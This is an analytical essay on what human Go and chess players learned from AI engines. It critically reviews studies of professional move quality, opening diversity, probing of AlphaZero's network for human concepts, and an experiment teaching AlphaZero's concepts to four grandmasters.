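Losses per move barely changed while players had only AlphaGo's games, then fell markedly once they had open engines. Shin and colleagues' month-by-month estimates show that, for players with access to engines, losses were not clearly different from those at the start of the data in most months before Leela Zero's release, but were in most months after it. For the conscripts, losses were clearly different only in April 2018. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned little from the engine's moves alone but did learn from seeing its reasoning. They recommend that designers who want AI to improve human decisions make its outputs understandable, so that people don't have to memorise them.

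The timing supports part of this conclusion. Players probably did learn more from engines they could run than from AlphaGo's published games, but the comparison with conscripts is too imprecise to confirm it. In the longer account of the study, Shin and colleagues estimate that players with access improved by 0.076 percentage points per move more than conscripts in the AlphaGo period, with a standard error of 0.133. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a gain of 0.34 to a loss of 0.18, a range that includes the 0.278 gain they found after Leela Zero's release. Only the later estimate is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two effects differ.

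Shin and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of seeing variations from the effects of more material, more relevant material and more time. For most of the period before October 2017, players had only a handful of AlphaGo's games to study. Afterwards, anyone with an engine could analyse as many positions as she liked, including the ones she had just misplayed, and players had had longer to absorb the new ideas. The date also doesn't cleanly separate the two periods, because the neural version of Leela had already been public for eight months.

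### Reasons or examples

The word "reasoning" also overstates what Lizzie displays. It can show, for example, that a move leads to a 46% chance of winning and which ten moves the engine predicts will follow, but not why the resulting position is worse. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues describe the same kind of program as one that doesn't explain itself.

The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts that learning the reasons behind the programs' moves helped players much. In a note to an essay on Go, he writes that the players he sees discussing Lizzie online mostly use it to find the moves at which their chance of winning suddenly dropped. He suggests that open engines helped because players could see a great many examples of strong play and absorb the patterns. On this view, reasoning may even have been holding players back. They prefer rules that they can explain and apply in their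 heads, such as the old rule against invading a corner early, while an engine evaluates each position without needing such rules. A player who has seen thousands of an engine's moves could learn to judge positions in a similar way without being able to explain how.

Karlsson offers this as a guess, and his evidence comes from amateurs. He also says that some young chess grandmasters reached that level largely by playing speed chess online for ten or more hours a day, but he names no source. Shin Jin-seo, the best Go player in the world, describes something similar in an interview that Choi and colleagues quote. He says players learn from engines by seeing the chance of winning after each move. A drop from 60% to 40% is an error, and a drop from 80% to 20% is a critical mistake. Players used to replay their games together to find such moves, and he calls those discussions "almost meaningless"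 now. Players still have to work out for themselves why a move was a mistake, because the percentages only show that it was.

A strong amateur who replied to Karlsson's essay thinks the two explanations are compatible. He finds a single engine move almost useless for learning, because a small change in the surrounding stones can make a different move best. So when the engine recommends a move that seems to have an obvious refutation, he plays the refutation to see why it fails. If it fails because of one particular stone, he knows to look for that stone next time. He could not do this with a fixed set of AlphaGo's games. The result may still be pattern recognition, but the variations help him find which part of the pattern matters.

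This seems the most likely account of how strong players learn from engines. It explains why access to an engine mattered without assuming that the engine gives reasons. It also implies that the benefit depends on the player, who has to think of the right questions and be strong enough to understand the answers.

An experiment could distinguish understanding from copying. Researchers could show one group of professionals only the engine's best moves and winning chances, let another group explore variations, and give both groups the same number of positions and hours. They would then test everyone without an engine on pairs of positions that look alike but need different moves. Players who had learned only what a position looks like would tend to give the same answer to both positions in a pair.

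Karlsson's essay overstates one piece of evidence against copying. It attributes about 40% of the improvement to moves players could have memorised from the engine and 60% to other moves, but in Shin and colleagues' study those percentages are the shares of all moves that did and did not match KataGo's choice. Together, the results make it very likely that professionals learned more than fixed sequences, but they don't show whether players gained ideas they could state or only better intuition about positions.

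### Fewer corner sequences

Copying is much easier to see in the corners. For *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues analyzed almost 70,000 professional games and treated the standard eight-move corner sequences as the players' accumulated knowledge. They calculated each sequence's share of the total for each year. They counted a sequence as new knowledge if it was rare before the engines and became common afterwards, which shows that players adopted it but not whether they understood it.

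The new standard sequences seem better than the old ones. A standard sequence is supposed to leave both players with equal chances, and by the engine's estimates the new ones come closer to that.

Choi and colleagues measured diversity in two ways. The simpler is the combined share of the four most popular sequences, which stayed between about 8% and 13% for some 15 years before the engines and then jumped to as much as 37%. The other is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market:

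$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the share of sequence *i*. If players used 200 sequences equally often, each share would be 0.005 and the index would be 200 × 0.005² = 0.005. With 20 equally common sequences, it would be 0.05. The actual index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, a loss of variety equivalent to going from 200 equally common sequences to 20.

Because the index squares each share, it depends mostly on the largest ones. The most popular new sequence reached 18.7%, which contributes 0.035 to the index. If it peaked in the same year as the index, that one sequence accounts for most of the tenfold rise. The share of the top four is less sensitive to a single popular sequence, and it still about tripled.

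Choi and colleagues attribute the convergence to engines ranking moves by a single number, the chance of winning. Before 2017, a player could choose a corner sequence that suited her style, and nobody could prove that it was slightly worse. Now every player sees the same ranking. Players also spend less time on these sequences than they used to, and more on the later part of the game, where preparation can't help them. This fits the idea that they are recalling the corner moves, which may be a sensible use of memory because it saves thinking time for positions where they need it.

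The best players changed most. Choi and colleagues compared the top and bottom tenths of the yearly rankings:

| Players | Share of the ten leading sequences of 2021, in 2003 | Share in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 4.02% | 66.8% |
| Bottom tenth | 2.48% | 52.6% |

The strongest professionals adopted the engines' sequences most eagerly. One explanation is that engines don't explain their moves, so a player needs great skill to understand a new sequence and continue correctly after it. This is plausible, since a player who learns eight moves without the follow-ups can get into trouble at move nine. But the figures don't show that top players understood more. They may have more time to prepare, or more to lose from a slightly inferior opening, and they often meet opponents who have studied the same lines. Despite adopting the sequences more eagerly, the strongest professionals reduced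 their losses slightly less than weaker ones did.

### New compared with the past, alike compared with each other

Novelty rose over the same years, although variety in the corners fell. Both can be true because Shin and colleagues compare each game with all earlier games, while Choi and colleagues compare games from the same year with one another. If every professional switched in one season to the same ten new sequences, their play would be very uniform even though it looked very different from past play.

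The two teams also measure different things, since the Novelty Index follows the order of moves on the whole board, while the diversity measures stop at eight moves in one corner. If one player begins a popular corner sequence at move 6 and another begins it at move 19, with different stones elsewhere, their games count as alike in the corner but different as a whole. Professionals could therefore be combining fewer standard corner sequences in more ways.

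Copying one new opening should raise novelty only temporarily, because later games that repeat the same moves no longer count as new. Novelty would stay higher only if players kept departing from what others had just played.

Shin and colleagues checked whether players had copied those departures from engines. They had an engine generate 600,000 moves by playing itself, treated these games as if they had been played just before the superhuman programs arrived, and recalculated the novelty index. An opening that players had copied from such games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed, and it also appeared when they looked only at novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice.

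So players were not just replaying the games that an engine plays against itself. But 600,000 moves make up only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, and professionals don't study by replaying such games. A player preparing for a match enters the moves her opponent likes and looks up the engine's replies. The resulting line is half human and half engine, so it would rarely appear in the engine's own games, even if she had memorised every reply.

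## Which human chess concepts AlphaZero learned by itself

Professionals had to guess at the reasons for a program's moves, and it wasn't certain that the programs used any concepts a person would recognise. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) took more than a hundred concepts that chess players and programmers already used and tested whether they could recover each one from the network's internal activity. Most of the team worked at DeepMind or Google, and one member was Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007.

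### Reading king safety out of a network

The researchers mainly used linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a known quantity from the numbers inside a network. King safety is a good quantity to test because AlphaZero's input describes where the pieces stand but not how exposed a king is.

The probe needs examples with known answers, which for king safety came from Stockfish 8. Its handmade formula scores a king's safety from factors such as the pawns sheltering it and the enemy pieces attacking nearby squares. McGrath and colleagues drew positions from 100,000 human games, removed duplicates and calculated each position's score. They used 100,000 positions to fit the probe and another 30,000 to test it.

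They then ran the same positions through AlphaZero's network, without any search. The network has 20 layers, and each one turns a long list of numbers into a new list. For a given layer, the probe multiplies every number *a*<sub>i</sub> in the list by a weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, adds the results together, and adds a constant *b*:

$$\hat{s} = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b$$

The result, *ŝ*, is the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score *s*. Fitting the probe means finding the weights that make this quantity smallest over the 100,000 positions:

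$$\text{average of } (s-\hat{s})^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses relatively few of the numbers. Training changes only the probe, not AlphaZero's network.

The probe's score on the test positions is *r*², the share of the variation in king safety that it accounts for. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 100 and the probe's error is 25, *r*² is 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the player is in check, the probe gives a probability instead, and its score is its accuracy, rescaled so that coin-flipping gets zero.

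McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each layer of the network, using versions saved at different points in a million-step training run. They could then see when in training a concept became readable, and how deep in the network.

A probe might score well because it computes the concept itself, so the researchers also fitted probes to the raw input and to an untrained network. If those probes score poorly and a probe on the trained network scores well, training must have made the information easier to extract. Probes fitted to random answers scored zero everywhere.

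Even so, a probe's good score shows only that the network contains the information in an accessible form. The network may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something else that tends to accompany the concept. In human games, the player with the more active pieces is often ahead in material too, so a probe for activity could get part of its score by detecting the material advantage.

### When the concepts appeared

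For many concepts, the probes recovered little until about 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off at around layer 10. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports an *r*² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score.

The probes recovered Stockfish's score for threats more accurately as AlphaZero improved, then less accurately as it got stronger still. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later layers. AlphaZero may have replaced these crude human formulas with something more accurate, or it may have kept the information in a form a linear probe can't extract. The same uncertainty applies to the concepts the probes failed to find at all, which were mostly about pawns, according to the preprint.

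McGrath and colleagues also reversed the method and tried to predict the estimate of AlphaZero's value network from human concepts alone. When their formula used only the difference between the two players' numbers of each kind of piece, its weights approached the usual piece values after about 128,000 training steps. In a formula using six of Stockfish's broader scores, material and space began to matter at 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility appeared only after 8,000 and became important from about 32,000.

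The sixth, "imbalance", adjusts for particular combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops. Its weight rose slightly for a short time, then fell back to almost zero. A probe could still recover it from the early layers but not from the last one, which suggests that the network computed something like imbalance but did not use it.

### Openings in training and in history

AlphaZero learned popular human openings over a short period of training. For the first 25,000 steps, the network spread its probability fairly evenly over all legal first moves. Over roughly the next 30,000, it adopted the two most popular human first moves, which push the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. It also increased the total probability it gave to four standard replies to the king's pawn from 20% to 80%. By then it had learned most of what it would learn about material and was beginning to take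 mobility into account, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that it needed these concepts to recognise a good opening. The timing fits this explanation, but they didn't test it by interfering with the concepts.

They compared the range of first moves with human history using entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of move *i*. White has 20 legal first moves, and if all are equally likely, *H* is 4.32 bits.

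| | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, start of training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps | 2.86 bits | about 7 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | about 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | about 3.7 |

Human players at first opened with the king's pawn in almost every game and slowly added alternatives, while AlphaZero started with all the opening moves and narrowed them down. Part of this contrast is inevitable, because an untrained network favours no move and can only become more selective. The human figures also describe a population of fairly expert players rather than one player's progress from her first game. AlphaZero ended up with a wider choice of openings than modern masters, which is more informative, although its self-play included deliberate randomness that may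 have kept some inferior moves in use.

The most surprising result was that separate training runs of AlphaZero came to prefer different replies to the Spanish Opening. Black has two main replies, the Berlin Defence and an older move that attacks White's bishop with the rook's pawn. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level, and many now rate the two as equal. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the Berlin a probability of 93% and 89%, and the other two gave the older move 89% and 86%.

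Nielsen thought AlphaZero chose the Berlin because it is a good opening. Results from these networks suggest that the program might have chosen the other move if DeepMind had trained it again. The percentages come from the network without search, so they don't show what the full program would have played. But anyone learning from a single self-taught program should expect some of its preferences to be due to chance in training.

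### Kramnik on four versions

Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. Each played 100 games against the next.

The 32,000-step version won every game against its predecessor. Kramnik thought the earlier version valued the pieces only crudely, so it entered exchanges that lost material. The later version valued them soundly.

The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 360 points. Kramnik found the stronger version somewhat better at everything, especially at judging king safety when the two sides had different material. The weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks.

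By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was much better at telling which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference in positional play and endgames. (The published result of this last match, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, adds up to only 80 games.)

His account matches the probe results in that AlphaZero learned about material first and king safety later, and he gave it before seeing the other results. However, he was a member of the team and would have known from the match scores which version was stronger. All four versions came from the first eighth of training, so his assessment describes how AlphaZero acquired knowledge that grandmasters already have.

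### What a search for human concepts can miss

McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only the concepts they tested for. Their successes don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is human, because nobody has a full list of what it knows. Most of the probes' scores stopped rising, or fell, around halfway through the network, and the researchers conclude that the later layers either choose the move or calculate features that their concepts don't cover. They also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without using human labels. They could make sense of some patterns, but not most of those in the later layers. Schut and colleagues later searched the network for concepts that people lack.

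Researchers have found human concepts in other game networks too. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used 10,000 Go games with human commentary. They used probes to predict from a network's activity whether a comment on a position would mention a term such as *atari*, the threat to capture stones on the next move. The probes worked on a network trained on human games and on one trained by reinforcement learning, so a network doesn't have to imitate people to pick up such concepts. The terms were easiest to predict from the later layers, whereas accuracy for most of the chess concepts levelled off about halfway through the network. The difference may come from the labels, since commentators mention what matters in a position, while Stockfish applies the same formulas to every position.

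McGrath and colleagues also accept that their probes show correlation, not causation. A program may not use the information that a probe finds in its network. Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, provides a good example. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) combined probes with tests of behaviour on an AlphaZero trained to play Hex on a 9 by 9 board. According to the summary in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), the network held information about which cells no longer mattered, but the program still played in them. A strong human player who knew that a cell was useless would not play there.

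Similar caution applies to modern Stockfish. In *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a thesis on explaining game programs, Pálsson (2024) found that how well a probe could read a concept correlated only moderately with the concept's importance. He also found differences between what Stockfish's neural network had learned and its older handmade evaluation.

### Calculation inside the network

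Researchers have to change a piece of information inside a network and see whether the output changes to show that the network uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats this check as an important part of probing. Recent work on Leela Chess Zero does this, and the results complicate the distinction between a network's immediate judgement and its search.

McGrath and colleagues had already seen signs that AlphaZero's network looked ahead. In the twelve positions where their probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. The network seemed to account for the capture in advance.

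In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found stronger evidence in Leela's policy network. They took puzzles with one winning line and altered each position slightly so that the winning move no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions, then copied its internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network's probability for the winning move fell sharply, the network had been relying on the information stored for that square. Copying the numbers for the square where the player would move after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect.

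Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to the seventh move of a line, counting both sides' moves, although the signal there was faint. When a position had two promising lines and he disrupted the squares in one, the network often switched to the other. He could also use probes to identify the opponent's replies, but copying the numbers for those squares had no significant direct effect. He suspects that the network uses the replies indirectly, in a way his method misses. He used puzzles that Leela solves and that are difficult for weaker networks, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

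AlphaGo Zero played strongly without search, which suggests that much of a program's skill might be positional judgement that a person could hope to learn. But if its network also calculates variations internally, as Leela's does, some of that skill is calculation, which a person would have to do more slowly.

Leela's network can also find the right move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. Playing its choices after twelve layers gave a rating of about 1,100, and playing its final choices gave almost 2,270, so most of the improvement came in the last three layers. But they collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the solution after an earlier layer but didn't choose it in the end. Nearly nine in ten involved a sacrifice, and in about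 two-thirds the network's final choice was a quiet move.

The look-ahead was still working in these positions. In 97% of them, the network's value estimate was higher after the solution than after the move it ranked first. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they shifted the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. Leela normally plays with a search, which would put almost all its visits on the solution in such positions. Without that search, someone who read the winning sacrifice from a middle layer would have understood the position but wrongly predicted that Leela would play the sacrifice.

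## The experiment that taught AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

Linear probes find only the concepts that researchers already know to look for. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts in AlphaZero's network that chess players lack, and to teach them to some of the world's best players. They posted a preprint in October 2023. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives the number of puzzles each player solved. Four grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions, and 24 of 51 new ones afterwards.

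This experiment comes closer to testing understanding than any of the statistics on professional games, because it compares scores on unseen positions before and after a lesson. How much the result means depends on how the researchers chose the concepts and on how much about fifty answers can show.

### Where to look in the network

The researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero, saved at different points in training and 75 Elo points apart, on positions from AlphaZero's own games. They kept the positions where the two versions preferred different moves. The stronger version's choice in these positions probably reflects something it learned late in training, which a grandmaster is less likely to know than basics such as the value of a rook.

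But a disagreement doesn't prove that the stronger version has learned something the weaker one hasn't. The weaker version is still an excellent player, and in some positions both moves may be equally good. Separate training runs of AlphaZero also preferred different replies to the Spanish Opening, apparently by chance.

For each position, the researchers then compared the line that the tree search chose with lines that it had rated lower or visited less, ignoring pairs that were about equal. They assumed that in the remaining pairs, the chosen line either contained more of something good, such as active pieces, or avoided something bad, such as losing a piece.

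They also had to decide which layers of the network to search, so they ran samples of 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions the activity covered in each layer. In the last layer of the main network, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. Two much smaller layers showed little or no difference.

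Schut and colleagues take the surplus as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't. They checked whether it came from more varied positions and found that it didn't, because the raw input covered slightly fewer directions for AlphaZero's games than for human ones. But the surplus is only 3 to 5%, and the network trained on AlphaZero's games, so it may just represent the kinds of positions found there in finer detail.

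### A vector that separates good lines from bad ones

A concept vector, *v*, has one weight for each number in a layer's activity, *z*, and the weighted sum gives the position a score, as in a linear probe. A probe learns its weights from human labels, whereas these researchers used only AlphaZero's preferences. They looked for weights that give positions in the chosen line a higher score than positions in the rejected lines:

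$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z^{+}_{t}\;\ge\; v^{\top}z^{-}_{t,j}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\; j\le\tilde{T}$$

The layer's activity after *t* moves of the chosen line is *z*<sup>+</sup><sub>t</sub>, and *z*<sup>−</sup><sub>t,j</sub> is its activity at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off after *j* moves. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which keeps most of them at zero. When the concept is something to avoid, the inequality points the other way. *T* is the length of the chosen line, and the last branch comes five moves before its end, so that every rejected line has room to develop. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so in practice the chosen line has to win by some margin.)

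Suppose a layer had only three numbers. At one point they are 2, 1 and 4 in the chosen line and 1, 1 and 4 in the rejected one. Later they are 3, 0 and 1 in the chosen line and 1, 2 and 1 in the rejected one. A vector that weights the first number by 1 and the others by 0 scores the chosen line higher both times, 2 to 1 and then 3 to 1.

The researchers searched two layers, each with 16,384 numbers. With so many weights and relatively few comparisons to satisfy, a vector that fits is easy to find. It may represent a concept that players have known for centuries, or an accident of one position. The researchers first checked that the method could recover known concepts. These included types of pieces, openings, Stockfish's built-in concepts and themes from a collection of strategic test positions, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess (jk_182, 2024).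 For unknown concepts they had no labels to check against, so they relied on two filters.

### The teachability filter

The first filter tested whether a student could learn anything from a vector. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the chosen line scored higher than a rejected line at every step. The student had to be able to play chess but not have learned the concept, so they used an earlier saved version of AlphaZero. They chose the latest one whose top move matched the teacher's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

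They trained this student on some of the prototypes by making the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_i),\,\pi_{\text{student}}(x_i)\big)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a prototype and π is the set of probabilities a network gives to the legal moves. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when teacher and student give every move the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. The researchers then counted how often the two chose the same move in prototypes the student had not trained on.

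Because any student improves when a much stronger player gives it the answers, the researchers also trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with the teacher's answers. Those copies improved much less than the students trained on prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students did as well on the test positions as they would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. The researchers discarded 97.6% of the vectors at this stage.

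Students taught with prototypes also did better on random positions than students taught with random positions. The prototypes were evidently good teaching material in general, so some of what the students learned wasn't specific to the concept. The same could be true of the grandmasters.

In the training curves Schut and colleagues show, the student had trained for only 16,000 steps. When Kramnik studied games played by a version with that little training, he thought it valued the pieces only crudely. An idea that helps such a student may not be new to a grandmaster, so the second filter has to establish that it is new.

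### The novelty filter

The second filter compared each vector with the directions that are most prominent in the network's activity during human games, *h*<sub>i</sub>, and during AlphaZero's games, *a*<sub>i</sub>. The researchers tried to rebuild the vector from the first *k* human directions, then from the first *k* AlphaZero directions, and compared the errors:

$$\text{novelty}_k=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i h_i\Big\rVert-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i a_i\Big\rVert$$

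A positive score means AlphaZero's games provide better building blocks for the vector than human games do. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The score measures novelty relative to what grandmasters play, so an idea they all understand but rarely get to use would also look novel. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure because they found novelty hard to judge by eye. Almost any plan in chess resembles some familiar theme, such as a sacrifice or a long-term weakness, but may still be new in how it applies to a particular arrangement of pieces.

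### The lesson

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to jk_182. All four have held a world championship title of some kind. Kramnik had worked on the DeepMind team that looked for human concepts in AlphaZero, so at least one already knew the program's style well. The results don't show who got which score.

The experiment had three phases. In the first, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, giving a move and describing their thinking. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line and some alternatives. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. They never named or described a concept, so the players had to infer what the examples had in common.

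According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. That allowed ten minutes to solve each of the twelve puzzles and five to study its solution. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake. This made lucky guesses less of a problem, although someone had to judge the reasoning.

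| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The journal article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points. That matches a score of 7 out of 16, as does the preprint's figure of 44%, but a score of 7 out of 15 would be a gain of 9 points. The total is almost the same either way.

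### A concept that one grandmaster learned

Two of the puzzles in Schut and colleagues' paper illustrate the same concept. In the first, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural square where it helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black pushes the h-pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3 after all.

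This loses no time, because each side has spent one extra move. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's choice, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

In AlphaZero's line, Black castles, the players exchange knights, and White's queen takes a pawn in the centre. Black's other knight goes to g4 and the queen comes under attack. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen. Black then takes the queen with a bishop, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth seven, and then carries on bringing out pieces. With Black's pawn on h6, the black king is vulnerable and White stands better, but White would be lost if the pawn were on h7.

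jk_182 points out another benefit. After the grandmaster's move, Black can exchange a knight, bring the other one to h5 and push the f-pawn, with a good position. The push is less effective once the h-pawn has moved.

In the second puzzle, White's king is on b1 and AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a queen move that neither captures anything nor gives check. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster commented that the move keeps a black knight out of e4, protects f4 and prepares a pawn push to b4. The push comes five moves later. It exposes White's king and lets Black's queen take the pawn with check. AlphaZero then gives up another pawn and a knight, and moves a rook across the board from h3 to a3. White is better at the end of the line.

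The grandmaster missed both ideas at first. They solved none of the four puzzles on this concept in the first phase and two of the four in the last. Schut and colleagues also show solved puzzles from the last phase, with solutions including 24.Bb3 for White and 22...Bc6 for Black. Both are again quiet moves, with no capture or check.

However, solving two out of four puzzles after solving none out of four is weak evidence about one concept. If this player could have solved exactly two of the eight puzzles without any lesson, a random split would have put both in the last batch 6 times out of 28, or about one time in five.

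### A concept that did not get across

The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster failed to learn. It involves giving up material for space, and its examples include the pawn moves 33.g4 and 18.a4. It is much easier to put into words than the concept with the bishop and the queen. Sadler and Regan had already covered sacrifices for space in *Game Changer*, and any elite player would know the general idea.

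The hard part is probably judging when the space is worth the material, and four examples may not be enough to learn that. The early 3-3 invasion in Go was similar. Every trained player knew the moves, but it was hard to judge what the wall was worth. Schut and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the uneven results, including puzzles that varied in difficulty and players who overthought them. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising answers might well reject a correct move for being too simple.

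### How much about fifty answers can show

If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 25% and 47% about one time in fifty, and the true gain would likely be between about 4 and 40 percentage points. So there was probably some improvement, but its size is very uncertain.

The answers aren't independent, because four puzzles in each batch share a concept and at least twelve share a player. Schut and colleagues therefore also compared results by concept. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12.

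That standard error looks wrong, at least if it is the usual kind. Players can gain or lose only whole puzzles. The least spread-out set of changes that fits the published totals is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three concepts without change and two losses of one, which gives a standard error of 0.32. With that error, the average gain is still statistically significant, since chance would produce it about 2% of the time, but it is much less secure than the article suggests.

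The improvement also depends heavily on the first grandmaster, who accounts for 5 of the 11 extra solutions and started from zero, so that player's score couldn't have fallen. The other three went from 13 out of 40 to 19 out of 39, a difference that chance would produce about one time in seven. Leaving out the best result weakens the evidence in any small study, but a solid finding would still hold without it.

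The grandmasters solved different puzzles before and after the teaching, but the puzzles were split at random, so one batch could be harder only by luck. The estimates of chance already allow for that, so using different puzzles is less of a flaw than it seems.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the study shows machine-guided discovery and teaching are possible at the highest human level.

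### What else could explain the improvement

Schut and colleagues mention that the solutions in the second phase may have prepared the players to look for strange moves, which could explain the results even if the players didn't learn the concepts. After seeing that the natural move was wrong in a dozen positions, a player will search differently in the next dozen. The researchers reply that players at this level always look for unobvious ideas, so the effect should be smaller for them than for weaker players. This is reasonable, but the grandmasters' low scores in the first phase show that they were not looking for ideas as unusual as AlphaZero's, or at least not finding them.

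A control group could have tested whether the concepts caused the grandmasters' improvement. Its members would have studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves from unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. If they had improved as much, the concepts would not explain the improvement. The researchers made nearly the same comparison with the student networks, but not with people.

Separating the effect of knowing the concepts from the effect of expecting strange moves would require many more players. If each accounted for half of the 22-point gain, a study would need roughly 310 answers per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the half due to the concepts. At twelve puzzles per player, that means 26 players in each of two groups, and there aren't even 26 players of world championship strength. Ordinary grandmasters could take part instead, but the researchers chose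 elite players because they thought only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn what lies beyond it.

### Matching AlphaZero

A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move. This standard is strict and may sometimes be unfair, because the researchers had deliberately looked for positions in which two very strong versions of the program disagreed. A grandmaster could choose the weaker version's move and get no credit, even though that version would almost certainly beat any human.

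The Go studies handled this better by measuring how much each move lowered the chance of winning. That measure would give a nearly perfect answer nearly full marks and show whether the grandmasters' remaining mistakes became smaller after the lesson. In some positions the scoring method hardly matters. In one printed example, for another concept, White's queen and rooks point at a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by taking a pawn on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero withdraws the queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board, which Schut and colleagues say is the only plan that keeps an advantage.

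They also point out that AlphaZero trained to play the best move, whereas people play to beat a particular opponent who gets tired and runs short of time. A grandmaster may know that a quiet queen move is objectively best and still prefer to attack.

The selection of concepts also limits the result. The filters kept fewer than 2% of the vectors, and the first filter kept only those that a network could learn from examples. So it isn't surprising that people could learn some of the remaining concepts from examples too. Most of the discarded vectors were probably noise or familiar ideas, but the first filter would also have removed any real knowledge that doesn't fit into a handful of positions. The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on such knowledge. The search also looked for only one concept behind each plan, although a plan may combine several, and it could find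 only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network.

### Concept or calculation

jk_182 doubts that the grandmasters learned much about concepts at all. In his view, a strong player often knows an idea and notices it in a position, but doesn't play the move because of something missed several moves later. Weighing up ideas can also be harder than finding them. The grandmasters may have chosen 9.Be3 because they couldn't calculate as well as AlphaZero, not because they lacked the concept of provoking a weakness.

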